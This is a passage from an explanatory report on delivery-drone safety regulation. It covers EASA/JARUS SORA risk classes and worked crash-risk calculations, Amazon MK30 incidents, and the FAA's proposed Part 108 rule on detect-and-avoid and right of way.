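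The operator also rates the chance of meeting crewed aircraft, from class a (so rare that the drone needs no detect-and-avoid system) to class d (busy airspace). The ground and air classes together give a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI. At higher levels, the drone must go out of control less often and the operator must provide more evidence that the operation is safe.

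| Air class | Final ground class 2 or less | Ground class 3 | Ground class 4 | Ground class 5 | Ground class 6 | Ground class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

An MK30 in ground class 5 would be at level IV in all but the busiest airspace. A proven parachute could bring it to ground class 4, but that would lower the level to III only in air classes a and b.

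JARUS says that airspace at very low heights near obstacles can count as class a, because crewed aircraft generally stay out of it. Flying there reduces the risk of meeting a crewed aircraft but makes the drone more likely to hit an obstacle, and this doesn't change its ground class. In class b below 500 ft, JARUS expects drones to avoid aircraft mostly by descending rapidly, which takes them towards cranes and cables. In February 2025, an MK30 at Pendleton struck a cart after descending to avoid another drone.

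### What the operator has to prove

The assurance level sets how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, covering areas such as maintenance, crew training, radio links and drone design. For a "low" requirement the operator declares that it has met the objective, for "medium" it supplies evidence such as test results, and for "high" an independent body checks the evidence.

At level IV, the operating procedures and the drone's ability to cope with bad weather must both meet the high standard, while the design's general reliability needs to meet only the medium standard. The weather objective is the most relevant to a lidar that misidentifies rain as the ground. None of the 17 objectives mentions obstacles, so an authority that wants proof that a drone can detect a cable has to ask for it under a broader heading, such as system safety.

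In Europe, the evidence about the drone's design consists mostly of declarations up to level III, according to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025). At level IV, the designer needs a verification report from EASA, and at levels V and VI a type certificate, which airliners also need. The stricter requirements at level IV are why Cernan and colleagues care about one point of ground risk.

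The operator must also show that an out-of-control drone would not fly into more crowded areas. JARUS has the operator check the population within three minutes' flight at top speed, or within 5 km if that is farther. For an MK30, the distance is about 6 km.

### The sum beneath the classes

The ground risk classes stand in for a multiplication:

expected deaths per flight hour = crash rate × people per m² × area struck × chance that a person struck dies

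As an illustration, suppose a drone crashes once in 10,000 flight hours over a suburb with 1,500 people per km², or 0.0015 per m². Each crash covers 10 m² and kills anyone within it. These inputs are assumptions, not measurements of any operator. The result is

10⁻⁴ × 0.0015 × 10 × 1 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶,

half as much again as the target of 10⁻⁶. To meet the target, the crash rate would have to be below

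10⁻⁶ / (0.0015 × 10 × 1) ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

or one crash per 15,000 flight hours. At the ten and a half minutes that Amazon's test flights averaged, that is about 85,000 flights, or two weeks at Amazon's present volume.

The area struck is the easiest input to get badly wrong. Ten square metres is a circle 1.8 m in radius, which is half the width of a 3 m drone plus 0.3 m for the person's own body. It assumes that the drone drops straight down and stays where it lands. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) give a model for a drone that comes down at an angle of 35° and then slides until it is too slow to kill. For a 36 kg drone 3 m across, flying at 30 m/s, the lethal part of the glide is 2.6 m long and the slide adds 16 m. After a 40% reduction for obstacles in the way, the area is about 47 m². Applying the model's formulas to the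 same illustrative crash rate and density gives these results:

| How the drone comes down | Area struck | Deaths per hour at 10⁻⁴ crashes per hour | Flight hours per crash needed to meet the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight down, no bounce or debris | 10 m² | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 15,000 |
| Straight down, with bounce and debris | 27 m² | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 41,000 |
| Glide and slide at 30 m/s | 47 m² | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 70,000 |
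| Standard value for drones up to 3 m | 65 m² | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 98,000 |

EASA does not let winged drones use the straight-down model, so an aircraft like the MK30 would have to use one of the last two rows. Each area is defined as the one in which EASA expects anyone present to die. Even the larger areas may be too small for some crashes. During EASA's consultation, a commenter objected that the models neglect drones that fly into the ground under control at a shallow angle, as a drone with a wrong height estimate might. EASA partly accepted the comment.

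Good data on crash rates are scarce. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022), a study of Seoul, uses a published figure of 30 system failures per million flight hours. With the illustrative area of 10 m², this gives 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, less than half of SORA's limit. But the figure covers only system failures, so it leaves out crashes in which every system was working, such as a drone flying into a crane.

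Amazon's drones had two known collisions near homes in 2026, in fewer than a million flights. If its deliveries last as long as its test flights, that is at least one collision per 88,000 flight hours. This rate would easily meet the target with an area of 10 m² but narrowly miss it with 65 m². However, the drone did not drop from cruising height in either collision.

### How hard a falling drone hits

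A 36 kg drone falling 60 m without air resistance hits the ground with

E = m g h = 36 × 9.81 × 60 ≈ 21,000 joules,

at 34 m/s (77 mph). With EASA's drag figures, it would land at about 28 m/s with roughly 14,500 joules.

In its model, EASA treats 290 joules as the most energy a drone can have without being lethal, and describes this as a limit for a blow to a limb. The falling drone has 50 to 73 times as much. A 36 kg object exceeds 290 joules after falling just 82 cm. Under a parachute at 5 m/s, it would land with 450 joules, and it would have to descend at 4 m/s or slower to stay within the limit.

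American rules for small drones flown over people set lower limits, equivalent to a blow from a rigid object with 11 or 25 foot-pounds of energy (15 or 34 joules), because they are meant to prevent serious injuries as well as deaths. The Seoul study estimates an 8% to 10% chance of death when a 1.1 kg drone falls 20 m, which is about 216 joules. *Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace* (2022) gives the same percentages for a fall of 30 m, or 324 joules. The difference matters for a camera drone, but an MK30 has at least 45 times the higher energy even with drag, so it is reasonable to assume that a direct hit would kill someone outdoors.

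It also means that making a large drone heavier barely changes the chance that a direct hit kills. C-UAS Hub's *Ground Risk Model for UAVs* summarises a paper in which Andrew Shelley criticises SORA because its ground risk keeps rising even where the probability of death does not. Some of that rise is justified because a bigger drone hits a bigger area.

### The record so far

There appears to be no public report of a delivery drone killing anyone on the ground. Most of the worst crashes happened at test sites. OPB's *Amazon drone deliveries nearly ready for prime time* (2022) cited FAA records showing that an Amazon drone crashed in testing almost every month between May 2021 and February 2022. It also reported ten serious crashes at the Pendleton range since 2018. Amazon said the monthly crashes involved a model it had since retired.

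In June 2021, the motors of an Amazon MK27 failed during a test in eastern Oregon and the drone fell 160 ft. The FAA's report, quoted in The Independent's *Amazon delivery drone sparked fire when it crashed into Oregon field*, describes it "tumbling in uncontrolled free fall". DroneDJ quotes the same report on the "intense lithium battery fire" that consumed the aircraft and spread to several acres of wheat stubble. The fall caused no injuries because nobody was underneath. In a dry suburb in summer, the fire could have done more harm than the impact.

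The best-documented cases over towns involve six drones: two in Tolleson, where a battery also burned, and one each in Waco, Richardson, Huntington Woods and Logan. The only reported injury was one person's smoke inhalation in Tolleson. The wider public mostly noticed the damage and disruption, especially the power cut that affected more than 2,000 homes in Logan.

This record is reassuring but weak evidence that the industry meets SORA's target. At the illustrative density, a crash would have a 1.5% chance of killing someone if it covers 10 m², or just under 10% if it covers 65 m². The chance of no deaths in six crashes is then 91% or 54%, so the record is consistent with either area. If delivery companies have flown three million flights of ten and a half minutes without a death, the true rate could still be as high as 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per flight hour by the rule of three, almost six times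 the target. Ruling out a rate above the target would take about 17 million such flights without a death.

### What the sum leaves out

SORA limits the risk of each flight hour and sets no limit on the number of hours. Jiang, Blom and Sharpanskykh (2020), in *Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations*, found that neither European nor American drone rules considered how risk adds up when many flights a year pass over the same people. They recommend a measure called individual risk, the chance that an unprotected person who is always at one spot dies in a year. If a drone's chance of killing that person is *R* on each of *N* flights, it is

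1 − (1 − R)ᴺ,

which is close to *N* × *R* when the risks are small. The Netherlands limits it to one in a million a year in populated areas around airports, transport routes and hazardous installations.

A drone operator could meet SORA's target and still exceed the Dutch limit. Suppose 200 drones a day fly over a house at 30 m/s and crash 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour, the rate that just met the target earlier. This equals 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ crashes per metre flown. If falling drones land evenly across a strip 50 m wide, the 10 m² around the person has the same area as a 20 cm length of the strip, so each flight has a 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of killing them. Over 73,000 flights a year, the risk is about nine in a million, nine times the Dutch limit, which would allow about 22 flights a day. Spreading flights over more routes would lower the risk to this household, but the expected number of deaths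 across the town would stay the same if the routes were equally populated.

Total deaths also rise as the industry grows. If Amazon reached its goal of 500 million deliveries a year and exactly met SORA's target, its drones would kill about 88 people a year. The public would be unlikely to accept that many deaths, however low the rate per flight hour.

Crashes also cluster in place and time. Suppose a ten-minute flight spends nine minutes over a district with 500 people per km² and one minute over a district with 5,000. With 10⁻⁴ crashes per hour spread evenly over the flight and 10 m² struck, the expected deaths are 0.95 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, just within the target. If half the crashes happen in that last minute, among trees and cables, the expected deaths rise to 2.75 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. SORA's rule of using the highest density guards against this underestimate, giving 5 × 10⁻⁶. A rate per hour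 can still mislead if most crashes happen during deliveries, because an operator could lower it by flying further between deliveries. An average rate also can't capture a morning like the one in Tolleson, when any drone on one route faced the same crane.

The sum covers only the area the drone strikes, so it leaves out fire. One acre is about 4,000 m², so the 2021 fire covered hundreds of times as much ground as the 10 m² in the sum. Including fire would require a second term for the chance of a fire and the number of people it could reach. That term would depend on the season and on what the drone landed on.

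JARUS excludes financial and environmental harm from SORA, so the assessment doesn't count Logan Coomes's damaged garage roof or a hole that a drone might make in a wall. JARUS also leaves out damage to critical infrastructure, because countries differ in how seriously they treat it, and recommends a separate assessment with the organisation that runs the infrastructure. For the Logan landing, that would have been the electricity company.

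JARUS says that people involved in an operation should give informed consent, but SORA has no step for asking the people under the route whether they accept the risk. Under Jiang and colleagues' definitions, third parties bear the risk without benefiting from the flight, unlike a customer waiting for a parcel. Coomes, who had ordered nothing, was a third party in that sense. A national authority may weigh privacy and disruption to a community when deciding on an application, but SORA gives it no way to measure them.

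## Part 108: the United States rule for flight beyond the pilot's sight

The United States has no equivalent of SORA, the common method European regulators use to judge drone operations. The FAA approves delivery companies one at a time, but in August 2025 it proposed a standing rule, Part 108, that would replace much of this case-by-case approval.

### Certificates and exemptions

Most commercial drone pilots in the United States fly under Part 107, which covers drones below 55 lb and requires the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight. The FAA can waive the sight requirement for surveys and inspections, but not for a company that carries other people's goods for pay. Delivery firms that fly beyond visual line of sight therefore hold certificates under Part 135, the rules for charter airlines and air taxis. Wing received the first such certificate for a drone in 2019, and Amazon received one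 in 2020.

Part 135 is written for aircraft with a crew on board, so the firms also need exemptions from requirements that make no sense for a drone, such as keeping the flight manual in the cockpit. A drone over 55 lb needs a further exemption under section 44807 of American aviation law (DroneXL, *New FAA drone rules part 108 explained*, 2025). The 78 lb MK30s that struck the crane in Tolleson were flying under such exemptions.

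A maker can also ask the FAA to certify its design. The agency then writes criteria for that one model and invites public comment, as the FAA (2023) did for Wing's Hummingbird. In *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, the trade association AUVSI calls the whole arrangement a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" that has kept the industry small.

### Permits, certificates and declarations

The FAA's (2025) proposal, published on 7 August 2025, would cover drones of up to 1,320 lb flying at or below 400 ft AGL. *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*, by the law firm Pillsbury, describes two kinds of approval. A delivery company would need one of them, along with FAA approval for each area where it planned to fly.

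| | Permit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery fleet | Up to 100 drones | Larger fleets |
| Population categories | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Validity | 24 months | No fixed end |
| FAA scrutiny | Light | Review of the operation, a safety management system, a training programme and validation tests |

The population categories run from 1 (the emptiest areas) to 5 (the most crowded), and, as in SORA, operators face stricter requirements where there are more people below. Category 5 covers places within half a mile of a map cell that holds at least 2,500 people, mostly the centres of big cities. Drones could not fly over large open-air gatherings in any category.

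The FAA would no longer issue ordinary airworthiness certificates for these drones. Makers would instead test their aircraft against consensus standards, which industry committees write and the FAA accepts, and then file a declaration of compliance. They would also set the weather, speed and range limits that operators would have to follow. Amazon designs its own drones, so one company would declare that the MK30 complies, set its limits and fly it.

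Staff would not need pilot certificates. The operator would appoint a supervisor and "flight coordinators" and decide how to train them. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* warns that this could leave training standards uneven across the industry. The coordinators would give high-level commands instead of steering. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) surveyed the public comments and reports that many operators objected to losing manual control. The loss would matter little for obstacle avoidance, at least at Amazon, where flight monitors have no live video to steer by.

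### Keeping drones apart from one another

A second new rule, Part 146, would create automated data service providers. These companies would hold the flight plans of many operators and keep their drones apart. An operator could buy the service or become a provider itself.

The usual method is to reserve blocks of airspace for set periods. Suppose a drone flying at 30 m/s reserves a 500 m stretch of its route. It needs about 17 seconds to cross, and a 15-second margin at each end brings the reservation to 47 seconds. If another drone's plan crosses that stretch during those 47 seconds, the service rejects the plan, and the second drone has to leave later or cross at a different height. The provider also needs to monitor each flight to check that the drone stays within its reservation, because a strong headwind could make it late.

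This works only between aircraft that file plans. The Experimental Aircraft Association, a group for recreational pilots, points out in an analysis quoted by General Aviation News (2025) that the services are not currently compatible with air traffic control, and that drones would not transmit ADS-B, the radio broadcast that shows aircraft to one another. A pilot's ADS-B display would therefore not show delivery drones.

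The services could also close the airspace around a lost drone's last known position to all operators at once, but summaries of Part 146 describe a traffic service and do not mention such closures.

### What the proposal requires about cranes and cables

The published summaries describe a duty to avoid aircraft but no duty to detect obstacles such as cranes or cables. According to Pillsbury, drones would need technology to "automatically detect and avoid other aircraft", while operators would be responsible for identifying hazards and reading the notices that pilots receive. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* also refers to separating drones from other aircraft. The proposal is more than 700 pages long and could contain a clause on obstacles that the summaries omit, but the FAA's earlier decisions suggest that any such clause would be general.

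The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2020) for an Airobotics drone required the maker to demonstrate that the drone could detect and avoid "other aircraft and obstacles" only if the maker wanted approval for that capability. Later the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, asked the agency to require drones to detect other aircraft, as well as natural and artificial hazards. The FAA (2024) declined, calling the recommendations "too specific" for general criteria that already required makers to assess their systems for failures.

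Part 108 would leave the detail to consensus standards. The main one for detect-and-avoid, ASTM F3442, covers avoiding crewed aircraft and leaves terrain and obstacles to future work. Unless another standard covers them, a maker might be able to declare compliance for a drone that relies entirely on surveys to avoid cables.

Leaving makers this freedom makes some sense, because a drone that lowers parcels from 300 ft needs a cable detector less than one that descends to 13 ft, and a rule that named a particular sensor would soon be out of date. But a standard could require a result without naming a sensor. For example, it could require a drone to stop before reaching a 10 mm cable in 99% of test climbs, against both sky and foliage. The MK30's collisions near homes give no reason to think that makers will achieve this unless they are required to.

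The proposal would also let a drone within 400 ft of a structure in uncontrolled airspace fly up to 400 ft above the structure's top, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025). The drone could then climb over a tall mast instead of going around it. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* gives the proposed speed limit as 87 knots (45 m/s). With the braking and half-second reaction assumed earlier, a drone would need about 225 m to stop from that speed, more than twice the MK30's stopping distance.

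Operators would also have to report unplanned or precautionary landings and any flight that causes more than $500 in property damage. The landing in Waco and the crashes in Richardson and Huntington Woods would probably all have qualified. At present, the public learns of such events largely from residents' videos.

### Flying beside power lines

The proposal would create "shielded areas", including the air within 50 ft of power lines, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines. Crewed aircraft normally stay away from these structures, so the FAA expects none there and would give drones the right of way over all other aircraft. An advisory committee suggested a distance of 100 ft in 2022.

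Shielding protects a drone from aircraft by keeping it close to an obstacle. If a drone flying 50 ft (15 m) from a line turns towards it by mistake, it can stop in time, with the same half-second reaction, only if it is flying at 10 m/s or less. Shielding therefore suits a slow inspection drone better than a delivery drone at 30 m/s.

The air beside these structures is also busier than the proposal assumes. According to T&D World's *Safeguarding Human Flight Amid Drone Expansion*, helicopter crews load and unload there, deliver tools and install hardware. The article argues that the drone should give way because a helicopter carrying an external load or supporting a line crew can hardly dodge.

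### Detecting another aircraft

Engineers usually define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. To avoid one, a drone has to detect the other aircraft early enough to stay out of that zone.

Suppose a drone flying at 30 m/s meets a light aeroplane head-on at 50 m/s, closing at 80 m/s. The drone takes three seconds to confirm the detection and choose a response. It then needs about 6.6 seconds to descend 100 ft, if it accelerates downwards at 5 m/s² to a descent speed of 5 m/s. In those 9.6 seconds the gap shrinks by about 770 m. The drone must finish descending before the aeroplane is within 500 ft (152 m), so it has to detect the aeroplane at least 920 m away. If the drone was cruising at 200 ft, the descent also leaves it at 100 ft, where it may meet masts and trees.

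Radio gives the earliest warning of other aircraft. An ADS-B receiver is light and cheap, and can pick up the positions they broadcast from many kilometres away. Since 2020, American rules have required aircraft to carry ADS-B transmitters in most controlled airspace, but not in much of the low-level airspace where delivery drones fly. The FAA calls an aircraft that broadcasts nothing "non-cooperative". It may be an old aeroplane with no electrical system, a glider, a balloon, or a modern aircraft whose transmitter has failed.

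A drone needs its own sensors to find these. Radar works in darkness and cloud, but it uses more power than a receiver and can lose a distant aeroplane among echoes from the ground. A camera is lighter, but in the camera assumed earlier, an aeroplane with an 11 m wingspan is only about 30 pixels wide at 920 m, with a fuselage three pixels across and even thinner wings. Motion doesn't help much either, because an aircraft on a collision course at steady speed stays at the same point in the image and only grows.

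Zipline's microphones pick up sound from every direction at once. Sound reaches each microphone at a slightly different time, by up to 1.5 milliseconds for a pair half a metre apart, and the software calculates a direction from the differences. A noise made 2,000 m away, the limit of the microphones' range, takes more than five seconds to reach a drone flying towards the aeroplane at the speeds above, and by then the gap has shrunk to about 1,570 m. That still leaves about 20 seconds, twice what the descent needs. A glider, or a balloon between bursts of its burner, would be hard to detect by sound, and the drone's own propellers are the loudest thing nearby.

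### How ACAS sXu chooses a manoeuvre

Once a drone is tracking another aircraft, it must determine whether to move and which way. The FAA sponsored a family of programs for this, called ACAS X. ACAS Xu, the system that researchers compressed into neural networks, is the version for large drones, and ACAS sXu is the version for small ones. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, published the standard for ACAS sXu in 2022. ACAS sXu accepts tracks from radio, radar, cameras or sensors on the ground, and recommends turns, climbs and descents.

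Engineers compute the advice in advance. They divide the possible encounters into a very large number of states, each with its own distances, directions and speeds, and assign a large penalty to a near-collision and a small penalty to each manoeuvre. They then work backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each state.

Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and a descent carries a penalty of 5. While an aeroplane is far away, the chance of a near-collision might be 0.3% if the drone continues, because it can still descend later, and 0.1% if it descends now. The expected penalty is 3 points for continuing and 1 + 5 = 6 for descending, so the drone flies on. A few seconds later the chances might be 2% and 0.2%. The expected penalty is then 20 points for continuing and 7 for descending, so the drone descends. Raising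 the penalty for a manoeuvre reduces needless descents but makes the drone wait longer, the same trade-off that Uber's engineers faced with false alarms.

The tracks are never exact, so the program looks up the costs for several positions that fit the measurements and weights them by how likely each position is. When the other aircraft is also a small drone, the program uses a much smaller zone of 50 ft by 15 ft, so that two delivery drones on neighbouring streets don't keep steering away from each other.

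### Measuring detect-and-avoid by its risk ratio

The usual measure of such a system is its risk ratio:

risk ratio = (chance of a near-collision with the system) / (chance without it)

Both chances are calculated over the same set of encounters, which engineers normally simulate from recorded or modelled flight paths. A ratio of 1 means the system has no effect, and a ratio above 1 means the system increases the chance. ASTM F3442 allows a ratio of at most 0.18 against aircraft that broadcast their position and 0.30 against those that don't.

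Suppose 100,000 simulated encounters produce 2,000 near-collisions when the drone ignores the other aircraft and 300 when it uses its avoidance system. The ratio is 300/2,000 = 0.15, which meets the limit for broadcasting aircraft. Of the 300, the system might have failed to prevent 250 and caused the other 50 by moving the drone into the path of an aircraft it would otherwise have missed. Engineers count the two groups separately because a change that prevents more of the first can cause more of the second.

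The ratio depends heavily on which aircraft are in the sky. The table assumes that 70% of the aircraft a drone meets are broadcasting, that it meets one aircraft per 1,000 flight hours, and that 2% of those meetings would be near-collisions without an avoidance system. The last column applies these assumptions to 6,000 flights a day of ten and a half minutes each, or about 383,000 hours a year.

| Equipment | Ratio, broadcasting aircraft | Ratio, other aircraft | Combined ratio | Near-collisions a year |
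|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7.7 |
| Radio receiver only | 0.15 | 1 | 0.41 | 3.1 |
| Receiver plus radar, camera or microphones | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| Receiver only, and every aircraft broadcasts | 0.15 | None left | 0.15 | 1.1 |

The inputs are illustrative. The table leaves out pilots who spot the drone and avoid it, and most near-collisions end without contact. But the comparison between rows depends only on the ratios and the 70%. Giving every drone better sensors and giving every aircraft a beacon bring similar benefits, so a large part of the argument over Part 108 is about who should pay.

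### Who gives way to whom

American rules now give priority to the least manoeuvrable aircraft. A balloon has the right of way over every other category, a glider over a powered aeroplane, and small drones yield to all of them. The proposal would replace this at low height with a test based largely on whether an aircraft broadcasts its position.

| Where they meet | Crewed aircraft is broadcasting | Crewed aircraft is not broadcasting |
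|---|---|---|
| Shielded area | Crewed aircraft yields | Crewed aircraft yields |
| Most other airspace below 400 ft | Drone yields | Crewed aircraft yields |
| Around busy airports (Class B or C airspace), over Category 5 areas, or during take-off and landing at an airport or heliport | Drone yields | Drone yields |

The drone would have to be able to detect non-cooperative aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. Over an ordinary suburb in other airspace, it could rely on a radio receiver alone to detect other aircraft.

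The FAA's notice *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) reports that more than half of about 3,100 comments on the Part 108 proposal dealt with the right of way. The Federal Register's counter shows 1,025,014 comments on the same proposal. The notice doesn't explain the difference, though bulk submissions could account for it.

Pilots' groups object most to the case in the table where a drone that cannot detect an aeroplane has priority over it. Avoiding a collision then depends on the pilot seeing the drone. FAA guidance allows a pilot 12.5 seconds to spot another aircraft, recognise the danger and move out of the way. To have that long at a closing speed of 80 m/s, the pilot must spot the drone at 1,000 m, where an aircraft 3 m across appears a third as wide as the full moon. The proposal would require drones to have lights, but these help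 less by day.

AOPA, the private pilots' association, called the scheme "fraught with ambiguity and operational unrealities". It wants to keep the current order of priority and require drones to detect all aircraft, including those that don't broadcast their position. VAI, the helicopter industry's trade association, takes much the same position in *Part 108*, and FLYING's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* lists ALPA among the opponents. Crop-sprayers, firefighting aircraft and ambulance helicopters all work below 400 ft, so the people most exposed often have the best reasons to fly that low.

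Supporters of the proposal answer that such encounters are rare. In a comment to the FAA, Furchtgott-Roth, an economist at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, noted that aircraft must generally stay at least 500 ft from people and structures, and 1,000 ft above the highest obstacle in towns. This is a good argument for aeroplanes crossing a suburb, but a weaker one for helicopters, which may legally fly lower, and for aircraft making emergency landings.

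Drone operators also worry about weight and cost. Every kilogram of radar displaces a kilogram of parcel or battery, and some commenters told the FAA that detecting non-cooperative aircraft would require equipment that was prohibitively expensive and of unproven safety value. Alex Norman, a flight-operations executive, told Aerospace America that companies were unsure what equipment would satisfy the rule. Many commenters preferred to have crewed aircraft carry beacons, especially portable ones that cost less than a full ADS-B installation. A smaller group replied that drone operators, as the newcomers, should bear more of the cost. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B for all crewed flights below 500 ft but left out the requirement because of the cost to pilots.

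Equipment makers have interests on both sides, since requiring beacons would increase beacon sales and requiring detection would increase sales of radars and cameras. On 6 January 2026, the FAA held two listening sessions with drone manufacturers and industry associations. Some attendees supported mandatory detect-and-avoid. Others doubted that ADS-B was practical everywhere at low altitude, or asked the FAA to set a required performance and leave the technology open. A limit on the risk ratio would do that, letting companies choose between radar, cameras and microphones.

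The pilots have the better case on priority, because requiring a pilot to yield to a drone makes neither aircraft safer if neither has noticed the other. The operators have a reasonable case on cost. If portable beacons were cheap and reliable, requiring them at low altitude would do about as much good as fitting radar to every drone, except when a beacon failed in flight.

### The final rule

On 28 January 2026, the FAA reopened the comment period for 14 days, only for comments on right of way and beacons. An executive order of June 2025 had asked for a final rule within 240 days, and that deadline passed during the reopened comment period. The agency sent the final rule to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 10 July. On 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule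 was still under review.

The text is not public, so how the FAA has settled the right of way is unknown. All seven questions in its January notice concerned beacons and other ways for crewed aircraft to make themselves detectable, including whether a beacon should warn the pilot when it stops working. Under the proposal, a pilot whose beacon failed unnoticed would lose the right of way. None of the questions was about the drones' own sensors, which is weak evidence that the FAA was leaning towards wider use of beacons.

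The FAA will also have to settle in the final rule how companies already flying under Part 107 waivers move to Part 108. DLA Piper reports that drone associations found no clear route between the two and asked the FAA to recognise operators' safety records. Those records would be weaker evidence of safety after a major change to a drone's avoidance software.
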